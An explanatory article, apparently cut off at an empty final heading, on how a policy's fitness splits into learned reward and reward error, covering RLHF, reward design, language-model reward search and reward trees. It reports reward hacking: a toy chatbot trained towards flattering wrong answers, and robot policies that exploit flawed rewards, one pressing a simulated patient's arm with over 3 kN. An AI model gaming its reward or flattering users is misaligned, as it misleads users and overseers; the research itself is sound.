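# Why a policy that scores well on a learned reward may not be what people want, and how to measure the difference

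## The two things that decide a trained policy's fitness

Reward learning trains a computer program towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare samples of the program's behaviour, a statistical procedure turns their choices into a scoring function, and further training pushes the program towards behaviour that scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into a chatbot whose answers people like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring an objective from preferences between behaviours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of the final training of language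 models, alongside training on example answers and training against checkable results such as solutions to mathematics problems.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do or say, and here it is usually a neural network. A reward function, written R, assigns a number to a piece of behaviour. The fitness of that behaviour, written F, is how good it is by the standard of the people the system serves.

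### From comparisons to a policy

In the first of the procedure's three steps, annotators compare two behaviours, such as two answers to one question or two clips of a simulated robot, and mark the better one. As Bewley and Lecue (2022) explain in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, the usual reasons for asking for comparisons are that they take little mental effort or expertise and don't require the annotator to keep a fixed absolute scale in mind.

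The second step fits R to the judgements, usually with the Bradley–Terry model of a comparison. Each answer has an underlying worth. On a given occasion the annotator's impression of the answer equals that worth plus some random wobble, and the annotator picks whichever answer makes the better impression. If the wobble follows a particular curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between the two worths:

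P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A difference of 0 in worth gives the two answers an even chance of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher worth a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Fitting infers the worths from the choices. R is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts R to lower the loss, which is −log P for the choice the annotator made. The loss on a pair is 0.05 if R scores the chosen answer 3 points above the other and 3.05 if R scores it 3 points below. Bewley and Lecue used Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and they remark that the two models often behave alike.

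The third step trains the policy. The policy produces an answer, R scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before this step. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two. This divergence is the average, over answers the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is now than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and large when the trained policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gave. Without such a penalty, language models often end up producing nonsensical text, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues,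 2023).

### Expected reward and reward error

Bewley and Lecue, who experimented with reward functions that a person can read as a tree of simple tests, wrote that the true fitness of the policy this procedure produces depends on its expected reward under R and on the alignment of R to F. Reinforcement learning ordinarily maximizes the first quantity. They found no ready metric for the second because F is usually unknown, and they called assessing this alignment "a fuzzy, multi-faceted judgement" that requires an intuitive grasp of what R rewards and how it steers training. In their mathematics, they used the fitting loss as a proxy for alignment.

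A line of arithmetic makes the sentence exact. For any single behaviour, F = R − (R − F). Average both sides over the behaviours that a policy produces, and the result is

fitness of a policy = its expected learned reward − its reward error

where the reward error is the average of R − F over that policy's own behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the proxy gap. The expected learned reward costs almost nothing to measure: run the policy, score what comes out, take the mean. The reward error requires F for those same outputs, which means asking people to judge them with care.

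Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways. A plain correct answer has F = 6 and R = 6. A weak answer has F = 3 and R = 3. A flattering wrong answer has F = 2 but R = 9 because of the annotators' choices. Three policies mix these answers in different proportions.

| Policy | Plain correct | Weak | Flattering wrong | Expected R | Reward error | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 69% | 1% | 3.96 | 0.07 | 3.89 |
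| Trained on R | 10% | 0% | 90% | 8.70 | 6.30 | 2.40 |
| Always plain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |

The trained policy ranks first by R, with a wide margin, but last by F, below the policy it started from. The always-plain policy is the best of the three by F, although its R score is 2.7 points lower than the trained policy's. Training worked as designed, more than doubling expected reward. R is also mostly accurate, since it scores two of the three kinds of answer exactly right.

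### Why the subtraction needs common units

Subtracting one quantity from another makes sense only if they share a zero and a scale, and fitting R to comparisons does not determine the zero. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt (the question or instruction that the system answers). Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts. Adding 100 to every R in the example raises the trained policy's expected reward to 108.7 and its reward error to 106.3, but its fitness is still 2.4. No set of comparisons could distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimate converges to the real reward up to an additive constant,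 which more data would not determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

Gains over a reference policy don't have this problem, because the constant cancels as long as both policies answer the same prompts. In the example, the trained policy gains 4.74 in learned reward over the reference policy, but its reward error grows by 6.23, so its fitness falls by 1.49. The always-plain policy gains 2.04 in learned reward and its reward error falls by 0.07, so its fitness rises by 2.11. Shifting R doesn't change these figures, so careful work reports gains rather than absolute levels.

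F has to be on the same scale as R before one is subtracted from the other. Under Bradley–Terry, a one-point lead in R means a 73 per cent chance of winning a comparison, so the size of a point depends on how erratic the annotators were. A rating out of ten would have to be converted first.

In practice, the free constants carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the top 30 per cent from a pool of answers to many different prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for that prompt, which they estimated on separate answers. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, yet the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This included three models trained only on pairwise preferences,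 an objective that doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts. The information is useful for filtering a dataset, but it does not give R a zero point that matches F's.

### Where the error is measured and where it counts

The fitting loss measures how well R predicts annotators' choices on the label distribution, meaning the behaviours they saw. The identity instead uses R's error on the behaviour of the finished policy, which does not yet exist when the annotators make their choices.

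Suppose the annotators in the example compared pairs of answers from the reference policy. Only about 2 per cent of those pairs would contain one flattering answer and one answer of another kind. R orders all the other pairs correctly, so it would score very well on a test using new pairs from the same source. R scores flattering answers 7 points too high, and they make up 1 per cent of the reference policy's output, so that policy's reward error is 0.01 × 7 = 0.07. After training, flattering answers make up 90 per cent of the output, so the error is 0.90 × 7 = 6.3, which is 90 times larger even though R has not changed.

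The same thing tends to happen with other numbers, because training raises the share of the answers that R scores highest, and answers that R scores too highly are more likely to be among them. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Wang and colleagues describe how high scores go with quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were barely represented in the evaluator's training data. Theorists have since worked out bounds on how much fitness a policy can lose in this way, which is known as its regret.

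The KL penalty limits the drift because it penalises a policy for making once-rare answers common. Lambert derives the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If we treat the three kinds of answer as three single answers and set β = 2, the optimal policy gives plain answers 60 per cent of the time, weak ones 31 and flattering ones 9. Its learned reward is 5.34 and its fitness is 4.71, up from 3.89. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives flattering answers 93 per cent of the time, and its learned reward is 8.79 but its fitness is only 2.28. The reward function and the reference policy are the same in both cases, so the strength of the optimisation alone decides whether training helped.

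The penalty is crude, though, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether the move was an improvement. The β = 2 policy has a divergence of 0.37 from the reference policy, while the always-plain policy, the best in the table, has one of 1.20.

Researchers have two main ways around the missing F. One is to use a setting where somebody has written F down. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for instance, grades a learned reward by how closely its ranking of behaviours agrees with the ranking under a known ground-truth reward. This is useful for comparing methods, but in most cases that call for reward learning, the ground-truth reward is unknown. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) acknowledges that its own measures of alignment generally cannot be computed for the same reason.

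The other way to evaluate R is to train a policy on it and have people judge what the policy does, which at least tests the relevant behaviour. Casper and colleagues list three problems with this. The training is expensive and noisy, the result depends on incidental choices such as the algorithm and the size of the policy network, and human approval serves as both the training signal and the test. A flattering answer that won over annotators during training may well do so again in the test. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as an advantage of learning R separately that it can be evaluated in isolation, but by the arithmetic above, such an evaluation covers only the behaviours in the test set, and the policy's eventual behaviours may be quite different.

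### Whether there is a single F

All of this takes for granted that each behaviour has one fitness, and a number of critics deny it.

Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent, between annotators or between annotators and researchers, from three well-known RLHF projects, and conclude that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Even when each annotator is consistent, their pooled choices can be impossible for any reward function R to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Three annotators with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this result. Under Bradley–Terry, each of the three wins requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. Gaps around a closed loop must add up to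 zero, but these add up to 2.08, so no R fits.

Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of candidate answers grows. The second result assumes that every possible ranking of the answers has some chance of occurring. This seems unrealistic when one answer is correct and another is gibberish, but it is more plausible for matters of taste or politics.

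Individuals also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 59 per cent when the first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found similar instability in two public datasets. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

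Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such noise leans in one direction, contrary to the standard view that it averages out. In one dataset, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful, on a scale of 100, than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that people hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) goes further and questions whether a person has a "true reward function" at all.

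*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed as a single reward to maximise. The preferences behind the goal must be complete (any two options are either ranked or judged equal) and transitive (no cycles), and must meet further conditions on gambles and timing. Human judgements, especially pooled ones, clearly violate some of these conditions.

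The identity F = R − (R − F) needs weaker assumptions than the ones its critics attack. It only requires someone to state a standard that gives each behaviour a number, such as the average rating from a named panel under written instructions, or the score that two doctors settle on after checking the sources. Once the standard is fixed, the identity holds by arithmetic, even if F is not what a rational person would maximise or something everyone agrees on.

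The choice of standard can reverse the result. Suppose a second panel rates the chatbot's answers on first impression, without checking any facts, and gives the flattering answers 8. The policy and R are the same as in the table, but by this panel's standard the trained policy has a fitness of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8 and a reward error of only 0.9, and it comfortably beats the always-plain policy.

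Reward learning already involves a choice of this kind, usually an unstated one. Dong and colleagues recall an earlier result that the Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of comparisons each answer wins. In the three-way cycle each answer wins half its comparisons, so R scores all three the same. The Borda count also ignores how much better the winner was. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that the evaluator always values at 1, and an action B that the evaluator values at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and, because of an oversight, at 0 in the rest. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4. An R that looks faultless when F is defined as the likely winner of a vote would therefore have a large reward error when F is defined as average value.

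## Choosing a reward by the fitness it produces, from a gridworld to robots

Instead of learning a reward function from human comparisons, a designer can write many candidate rewards, train a policy on each, and keep the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea its standard form, which they took from biology. An animal's evolutionary fitness depends on how well it reproduces, but the animal learns from signals that evolution built in, such as the taste of food. Similarly, their agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns from a reward, while its designer judges it by a separate measure of fitness.

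Their definition starts from a particular agent, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments. Put the agent in one of the environments, let it learn from candidate r for a whole lifetime, and call the record of everything that happens h. The fitness function F assigns a number to h. The optimal reward is then

r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h)

The reward r doesn't have to resemble F. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, includes a direct translation of F among the candidate rewards, so by definition r* can't do worse than that translation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

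### The hungry–thirsty gridworld

The best-known of these experiments uses a 6-by-6 grid, split by barriers into four areas connected by gaps. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Hunger and thirst are on–off flags. Eating at the food cell switches hunger off for one step. Drinking at the water cell switches thirst off, and it then returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps. Eating fails while the agent is thirsty. Fitness rises by 1 for each step the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing to it directly.

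The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward that follows from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. After each step, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the new situation. The reward depends only on the two flags, so four numbers define a candidate reward. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, looking for the best learning settings for each.

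The obvious candidate gives a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. Even the best reward of this kind did very poorly. Rewards with two freely chosen values, one for hungry steps and one for the rest, did better, and many candidates that also took thirst into account did better still. The best of all was this one:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
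|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, and while it is hungry, thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 a step. Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty. They plotted the highest fitness that any candidate reward reached at each penalty size, and the curve had a narrow peak at 0.04. Every candidate that beat the best two-valued reward had a positive penalty.

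The agent needed the penalty for thirst because the benefit of drinking comes late. Without the penalty, drinking gains value in the agent's estimates only after the agent has drunk, crossed the grid before thirst returned, and eaten. The value of the meal must then propagate back along the route, one step at a time, over many trips. With the penalty, a drink raises the reward at once, by 0.04 on each of roughly ten steps, or about 0.4 in total. A step without hunger gives 0.5 or 1. A much larger penalty does harm because the agent usually walks back from the food thirsty, so the penalty reduces the reward from every trip to eat. Beyond some size, the agent gets more reward by staying beside the water. Some candidate rewards in the search kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best reward did, but the agent's fitness suffered because it ate too seldom.

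The zero point of the reward also matters. The agent's estimates all start very close to zero. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it works through the untried ones. If hungry steps give exactly zero, the estimates barely move before the first meal, and the agent explores mainly through its occasional random actions. Singh and colleagues presume this is why the obvious candidate failed. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best here, but it does change how well this agent learns. Bradley–Terry comparisons can't determine that constant.

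A second experiment showed the difference between reward and fitness more clearly. The grid now held two boxes, and a closed box contained food that escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best reward still gave a half-opened box a higher value than an ordinary hungry step (−0.01 against −0.05). The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and it ate efficiently as soon as food appeared. Under the best reward based on fitness alone, the agent still had to learn at that point that boxes led to food.

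### A faithful reward and an unfit policy

If the obvious candidate reward gives 1 for each step without hunger, its total over a lifetime equals the agent's fitness, so its reward error is zero for every policy. Fitness splits into expected reward and reward error, so the entire shortfall is in expected reward, which the agent never learned to earn. The best reward in the table differs from fitness in three of the four states but trains a much fitter policy. Choosing a reward only by how closely R matches F would therefore select the wrong one.

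The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem the reward-result gap. It defines the gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be optimising, which is the one a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover from its policy. For example, someone watching an agent that seldom eats would not guess that it was rewarded for eating. The causes listed in the paper include rewards that are too sparse, badly shaped or of the wrong order of magnitude, poor settings that stall training, and too little exploration.

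The definition is awkward to apply because many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A constant reward, for example, explains any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Where F is known, it is simpler to measure how far the trained policy's fitness falls below that of the best policy.

Leike and colleagues accept that closing the gap may mean tailoring the reward model to the agent's shortcomings, for instance by steering it away from unsafe states, "rather than just purely capturing the human's intentions". Such a reward has to both specify the goal and help a particular agent learn. A reward that helps one agent learn may not help another, and adding reward to aid learning can change the goal.

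### What experts write for the same task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found both problems in a version of the hungry–thirsty task with 200-step episodes. They first trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards under various settings and ranked the rewards by the fitness they produced. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07 between the old and new rankings, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

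They then trained four different algorithms on each of 107 rewards written by human experts. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode, while those trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged almost none. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

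For A2C and for PPO, a widely used relative of it, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain copy of fitness, the kind of reward that had done so badly in 2009. The earlier failure therefore had much more to do with the particular learner, which had small initial estimates and a single long life, than with the reward. Whether a reward function is good for training depends on the agent.

The experts were 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best entries earned a bonus. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if the best policy under it was as fit as the best policy under the reward that simply copies fitness. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards were valid. Only 14 were valid for every placement of food and water, so 53 per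 cent failed to encode the task.

The distance between food and water explains much of the difference. On the 6 by 6 grid, they can be 5 to 16 steps apart, and the chance that the agent drinks and then reaches the food before getting thirsty again falls from 59 per cent at 5 steps to 19 per cent at 16. A small reward for not being thirsty may do no harm when the walk is short, but over a long walk it can outweigh the reward from the few meals the agent would get.

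One expert gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty and not hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink for ever, because the agent can stand at the water and collect 0.3 on every step, although the values look reasonable as a ranking of how desirable the states are. Five in six of the experts described their method as ranking the states in this way, while 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would gather it at the water, but submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

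Almost all the experts (97 per cent) added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from fitness alone. Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted, meaning that an earlier reward they had tried beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure deserves less weight because the required margin was small (20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps per 200-step episode) and the test ignored the algorithm for which the expert had tuned the reward. Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a training setting to adjust to the algorithm, which puts the 2009 distinction into practice.

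### Language models that write reward code

Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because four numbers defined a reward. A reward for a robot hand is a small program that combines distances, angles and speeds, and the possibilities are endless. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the search to a language model. They started from the reward design problem, a formal definition that Singh and others had published in 2010. It consists of an environment M, a space of reward functions, a training algorithm 𝒜 and a fitness function F. In their own version, which they call reward generation, all of these are specified in code and a short text describes the task. The aim is to find

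the R that maximises F(𝒜(R))

where 𝒜(R) is the policy that results from training on R in M. The designer can use F only by submitting a policy and reading off its score. F might be the share of attempts in which the hand turns a cup by 180 degrees, which says a great deal about a finished policy and very little to a beginner that always scores zero.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, without any reward code, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each one trains a policy in simulation, and F scores the policies. Eureka then adds the best reward and a summary of its training to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on that reward. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task.

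The summary, called reward reflection, lists the value of every reward component, along with the fitness, at several points in training. The fitness alone shows that a reward failed but not which component was at fault. In one example, a robot hand has to rotate an object to a target angle. GPT-4 sharpened the term for being near the angle, changed the form of the term for keeping the fingertips close, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The final reward was 0.5 times the angle term plus 0.3 times the fingertip term minus 0.2 times the spin penalty. The task doesn't specify any of these weights, which are useful for their effect on training.

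Eureka's rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The comparison may have disadvantaged Eureka, since Ma and colleagues kept training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards. For nine of the tasks they report scores on a scale where 0 is the fitness reached by training directly on F and 1 is the fitness reached with the human reward. However, these results measure only F as the benchmark defines it. Each search trained up to 80 policies and used F to select one, which was then scored on F as well. If F misses something that people care about, both the search and the final score miss it too.

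Many variants followed, and it was hard to tell which of their ideas mattered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 published methods as different settings of one loop. The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods had the same budget of 40 trained policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of refining a single winner, performed best overall, and none of the other five consistently beat the rest.

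They also switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Most had small or unclear effects, and four clearly helped:

- evaluating the snapshot of each policy that earned most under its own reward
- giving the language model feedback in summarised form
- using task success as the fitness of a candidate
- including the last four turns of the search in the prompt

The third is a choice about F rather than the search. Over successive rounds, the policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to those supplied with the benchmarks, by a standard measure of distance.

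### When the stand-in for fitness is wrong

All these comparisons rest on benchmark scores, so two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, as they would have expected. They agreed well on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54), but these correlations are based on only 24 and 17 clips that both had rated.

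Completion ratings followed the benchmark score closely on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.57 on MuJoCo, a set of simple moving bodies; 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient; and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot walks and crawls.

The two lowest correlations have different causes. On Assistax the raters gave an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave 0.24. The human ratings were at fault, because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but at the camera's distance the raters often could not see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench the raters gave 0.10 and the benchmark gave 0.33, because the benchmark's reward counts upright forward motion that neither rater regarded as walking.

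Of 67 policies trained on the HumanoidBench tasks, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all 9 unnatural. This alone proves little about high scores, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, but it does show that high scores did not identify the behaviour the raters wanted.

The training algorithm is known to find strange solutions, so the researchers tested whether it was to blame by writing two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. The reference reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to face the way it is going or to put one foot in front of the other. The fault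 is therefore in the reference reward, and better training would not remove it.

The most alarming clip came from Assistax. A policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, but at one moment it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain, according to the international standard for robots that work beside people. The reference reward includes a term for contact force, but the score is summed over 1,000 steps, so it can stay high despite one moment of extreme force. The same policy scored badly on a second Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

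The panel was small, with two raters who were also the study's authors. They present their finding as a negative one that they expect most people to share, and it is hard to disagree about the backwards hopping and the crushed arm. Only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings. The researchers expect the problem to grow as search methods get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not test this, but a search that tries more rewards against a flawed F has more chances to find a policy that exploits the flaw.

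Many tasks have no F to search with. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted a driver for a racing game that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Nobody had a formula for that, so they asked a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to compare trained drivers in pairs. The model agreed 74 per cent of the time with people who knew the game, who agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. In each round a person also wrote comments on the winning driver. All 10 searches with these comments produced drivers that stayed within set limits for collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only 3 of 10 searches did.

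A judge model can largely replace the benchmark score. BIRD combines a few simple choices into a method that never sees the score and ranks candidates only by a model's ratings of video frames and other recorded data. It ranked above every published method in the comparison that did use the score, except REvolve. But the average discrepancy between the judge's ratings and the score almost doubled on the best policies, to about 0.42, while for human raters it stayed near 0.23 throughout. The judge may have been right in some of these disagreements, because the score itself was wrong on HumanoidBench.

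*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving such judges the quantities that video doesn't show, such as speed. The racing experiment supports this, since the model agreed with the human players 71 per cent of the time when given only the recorded race data, and 63 per cent when given only video.

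## Reward trees learned from human comparisons in four control tasks

It is hard to judge how far a learned reward departs from F when nobody can write F down. Bewley and Lecue treated this as largely a problem of legibility. They restricted R to a form that people can read, because people can't tell from a neural network's weights which behaviour it rewards. They then trained policies on such rewards in four simulated control tasks, each with a hand-written reward that they hid from the learner and used as F.

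### How a reward tree scores behaviour

A reward tree consists of yes/no tests on the numbers that describe the current state and action, such as whether a car is at least 5.84 units from its goal. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a single reward value. Since each test compares one number with a threshold, the leaves divide the possible states and actions into rectangular regions. The smallest example in the paper has one state variable s and one action variable a. The reward is −1 if s is below 0.5. If s is at least 0.5, the reward is 1 when a is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

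A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one episode, and its estimated fitness is the sum of the rewards over its steps. A trajectory with three steps in the −1 region, two in the 0 region and five in the 1 region has an estimated fitness of 2.

Using this sum makes an assumption about how people judge. Bewley and Lecue concede that a viewer may give extra weight to a clip's ending and its most intense moments, or may respond to what nearly happened. They showed the two clips side by side in endless loops to reduce the effect of memory. They kept the sum mainly because it lets any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm train on the result.

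### Growing the tree

Fitting every test and every reward at once would take far too much computation, so the algorithm solves a series of smaller problems and can repeat the series as new labels arrive.

The algorithm first estimates the fitness of whole trajectories. A person rates each pair of trajectories on a scale from 0 to 10, and the algorithm converts the rating into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that one is fitter than the other. Thurstone's model converts this probability into a difference in fitness, where 0.5 means no difference and 0.9 means a difference of 1.28 standard deviations. Least squares then assigns each trajectory a fitness value so that the differences between values match these estimates as closely as possible. Bewley and Lecue first tried the more popular Bradley–Terry model, but it put most trajectories near zero and a few outliers several orders of magnitude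 higher, and one mistaken label often reshuffled the ranking.

The algorithm then divides each trajectory's fitness equally among its steps, because a comparison doesn't show which steps decided the outcome. A region's reward is the average share of the steps inside it. Suppose one 200-step trajectory has a fitness of 100, which gives each step 0.5, and another has a fitness of −100, which gives each step −0.5. If the first spends 150 steps in a region and the second spends 50 there, the region's reward is (150 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.25.

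The tree starts as a single region. At each step, the algorithm tries splitting every region on every variable, at every value that occurs in the labelled data, and keeps the split that most reduces the variation among the shares inside the regions. It stops when the tree has 100 leaves. Then it undoes the splits one at a time, latest first, and measures each smaller tree's labelling loss on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the tree with the lowest loss after adding a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, which favours trees small enough to read and limits overfitting.

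Finally, the algorithm chooses which pairs to show next. Each region has a variance as well as an average reward, so every trajectory has a range of plausible fitness values. The algorithm takes an optimistic estimate for each trajectory, two standard deviations above the mean, and favours pairs with a high combined estimate. People therefore label trajectories whose fitness is uncertain and trajectories that the tree overrates. A policy drifts towards overrated behaviour in training, so labelling that behaviour can remove more reward error than labelling a random pair.

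### Four tasks and two sources of labels

In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it sets a craft down gently on a landing pad. In FoodLava, it moves through a walled maze, and the hidden reward is 1 for each step in the food corner and −1 for each step in the lava. In RoboCar, a car must get past four obstacles to reach a goal that changes position between episodes. The hidden reward falls with distance from the goal, includes a small penalty for touching an obstacle, and rises by 1 when the car is within 2 units of the goal.

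Some of the labels came from an oracle, a program that prefers whichever of two trajectories has the larger total hidden reward. It supplied 600 labels per task, which would take a person about an hour at ten a minute. The other labels came from an online survey in which 62 people, without access to the hidden reward, watched clips and rated ten pairs per task, 620 in all.

Bewley and Lecue also varied when the labelling happened. In the offline setting, the researchers first trained a pilot agent on the hidden reward and took the pairs from its trajectories, which ranged from poor to good. The algorithm then fitted one tree, and a new agent trained on it. In the online setting, the agent trained on the current tree while the labelling went on. Every ten episodes, the agent supplied new trajectories for comparison and the algorithm updated the tree, until the researchers froze it.

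With the hidden reward as F, they could plot each agent's learned reward and its fitness over the course of training.

| Task | Oracle, offline | 62 people, offline | Oracle, online | One person, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Level with the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly above the offline oracle result | Not run |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Fitness fell after the freeze; near the pilot with a later freeze |
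| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Failed | Slightly above the offline oracle result | Fitness fell after the freeze; near the pilot with a later freeze |
| RoboCar | Level with the pilot | Failed | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Not run |

Training on the trees always converged, even when the policy failed the task. A few hundred oracle labels were enough to rebuild a reward that trained agents nearly as well as the original. But in the offline FoodLava run with oracle labels, the nine-leaf tree's highest-reward region extended below the food, so some policies stopped just short of the food. Learned and true fitness agreed more closely on the pilot's trajectories than on those of the newly trained agent, which had moved away from the behaviour the labels covered.

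The participants also ranked the four tasks by how hard it was to give feedback. Their ranking predicted which tasks the method would succeed on with human labels.

### Causal confusion in RoboCar

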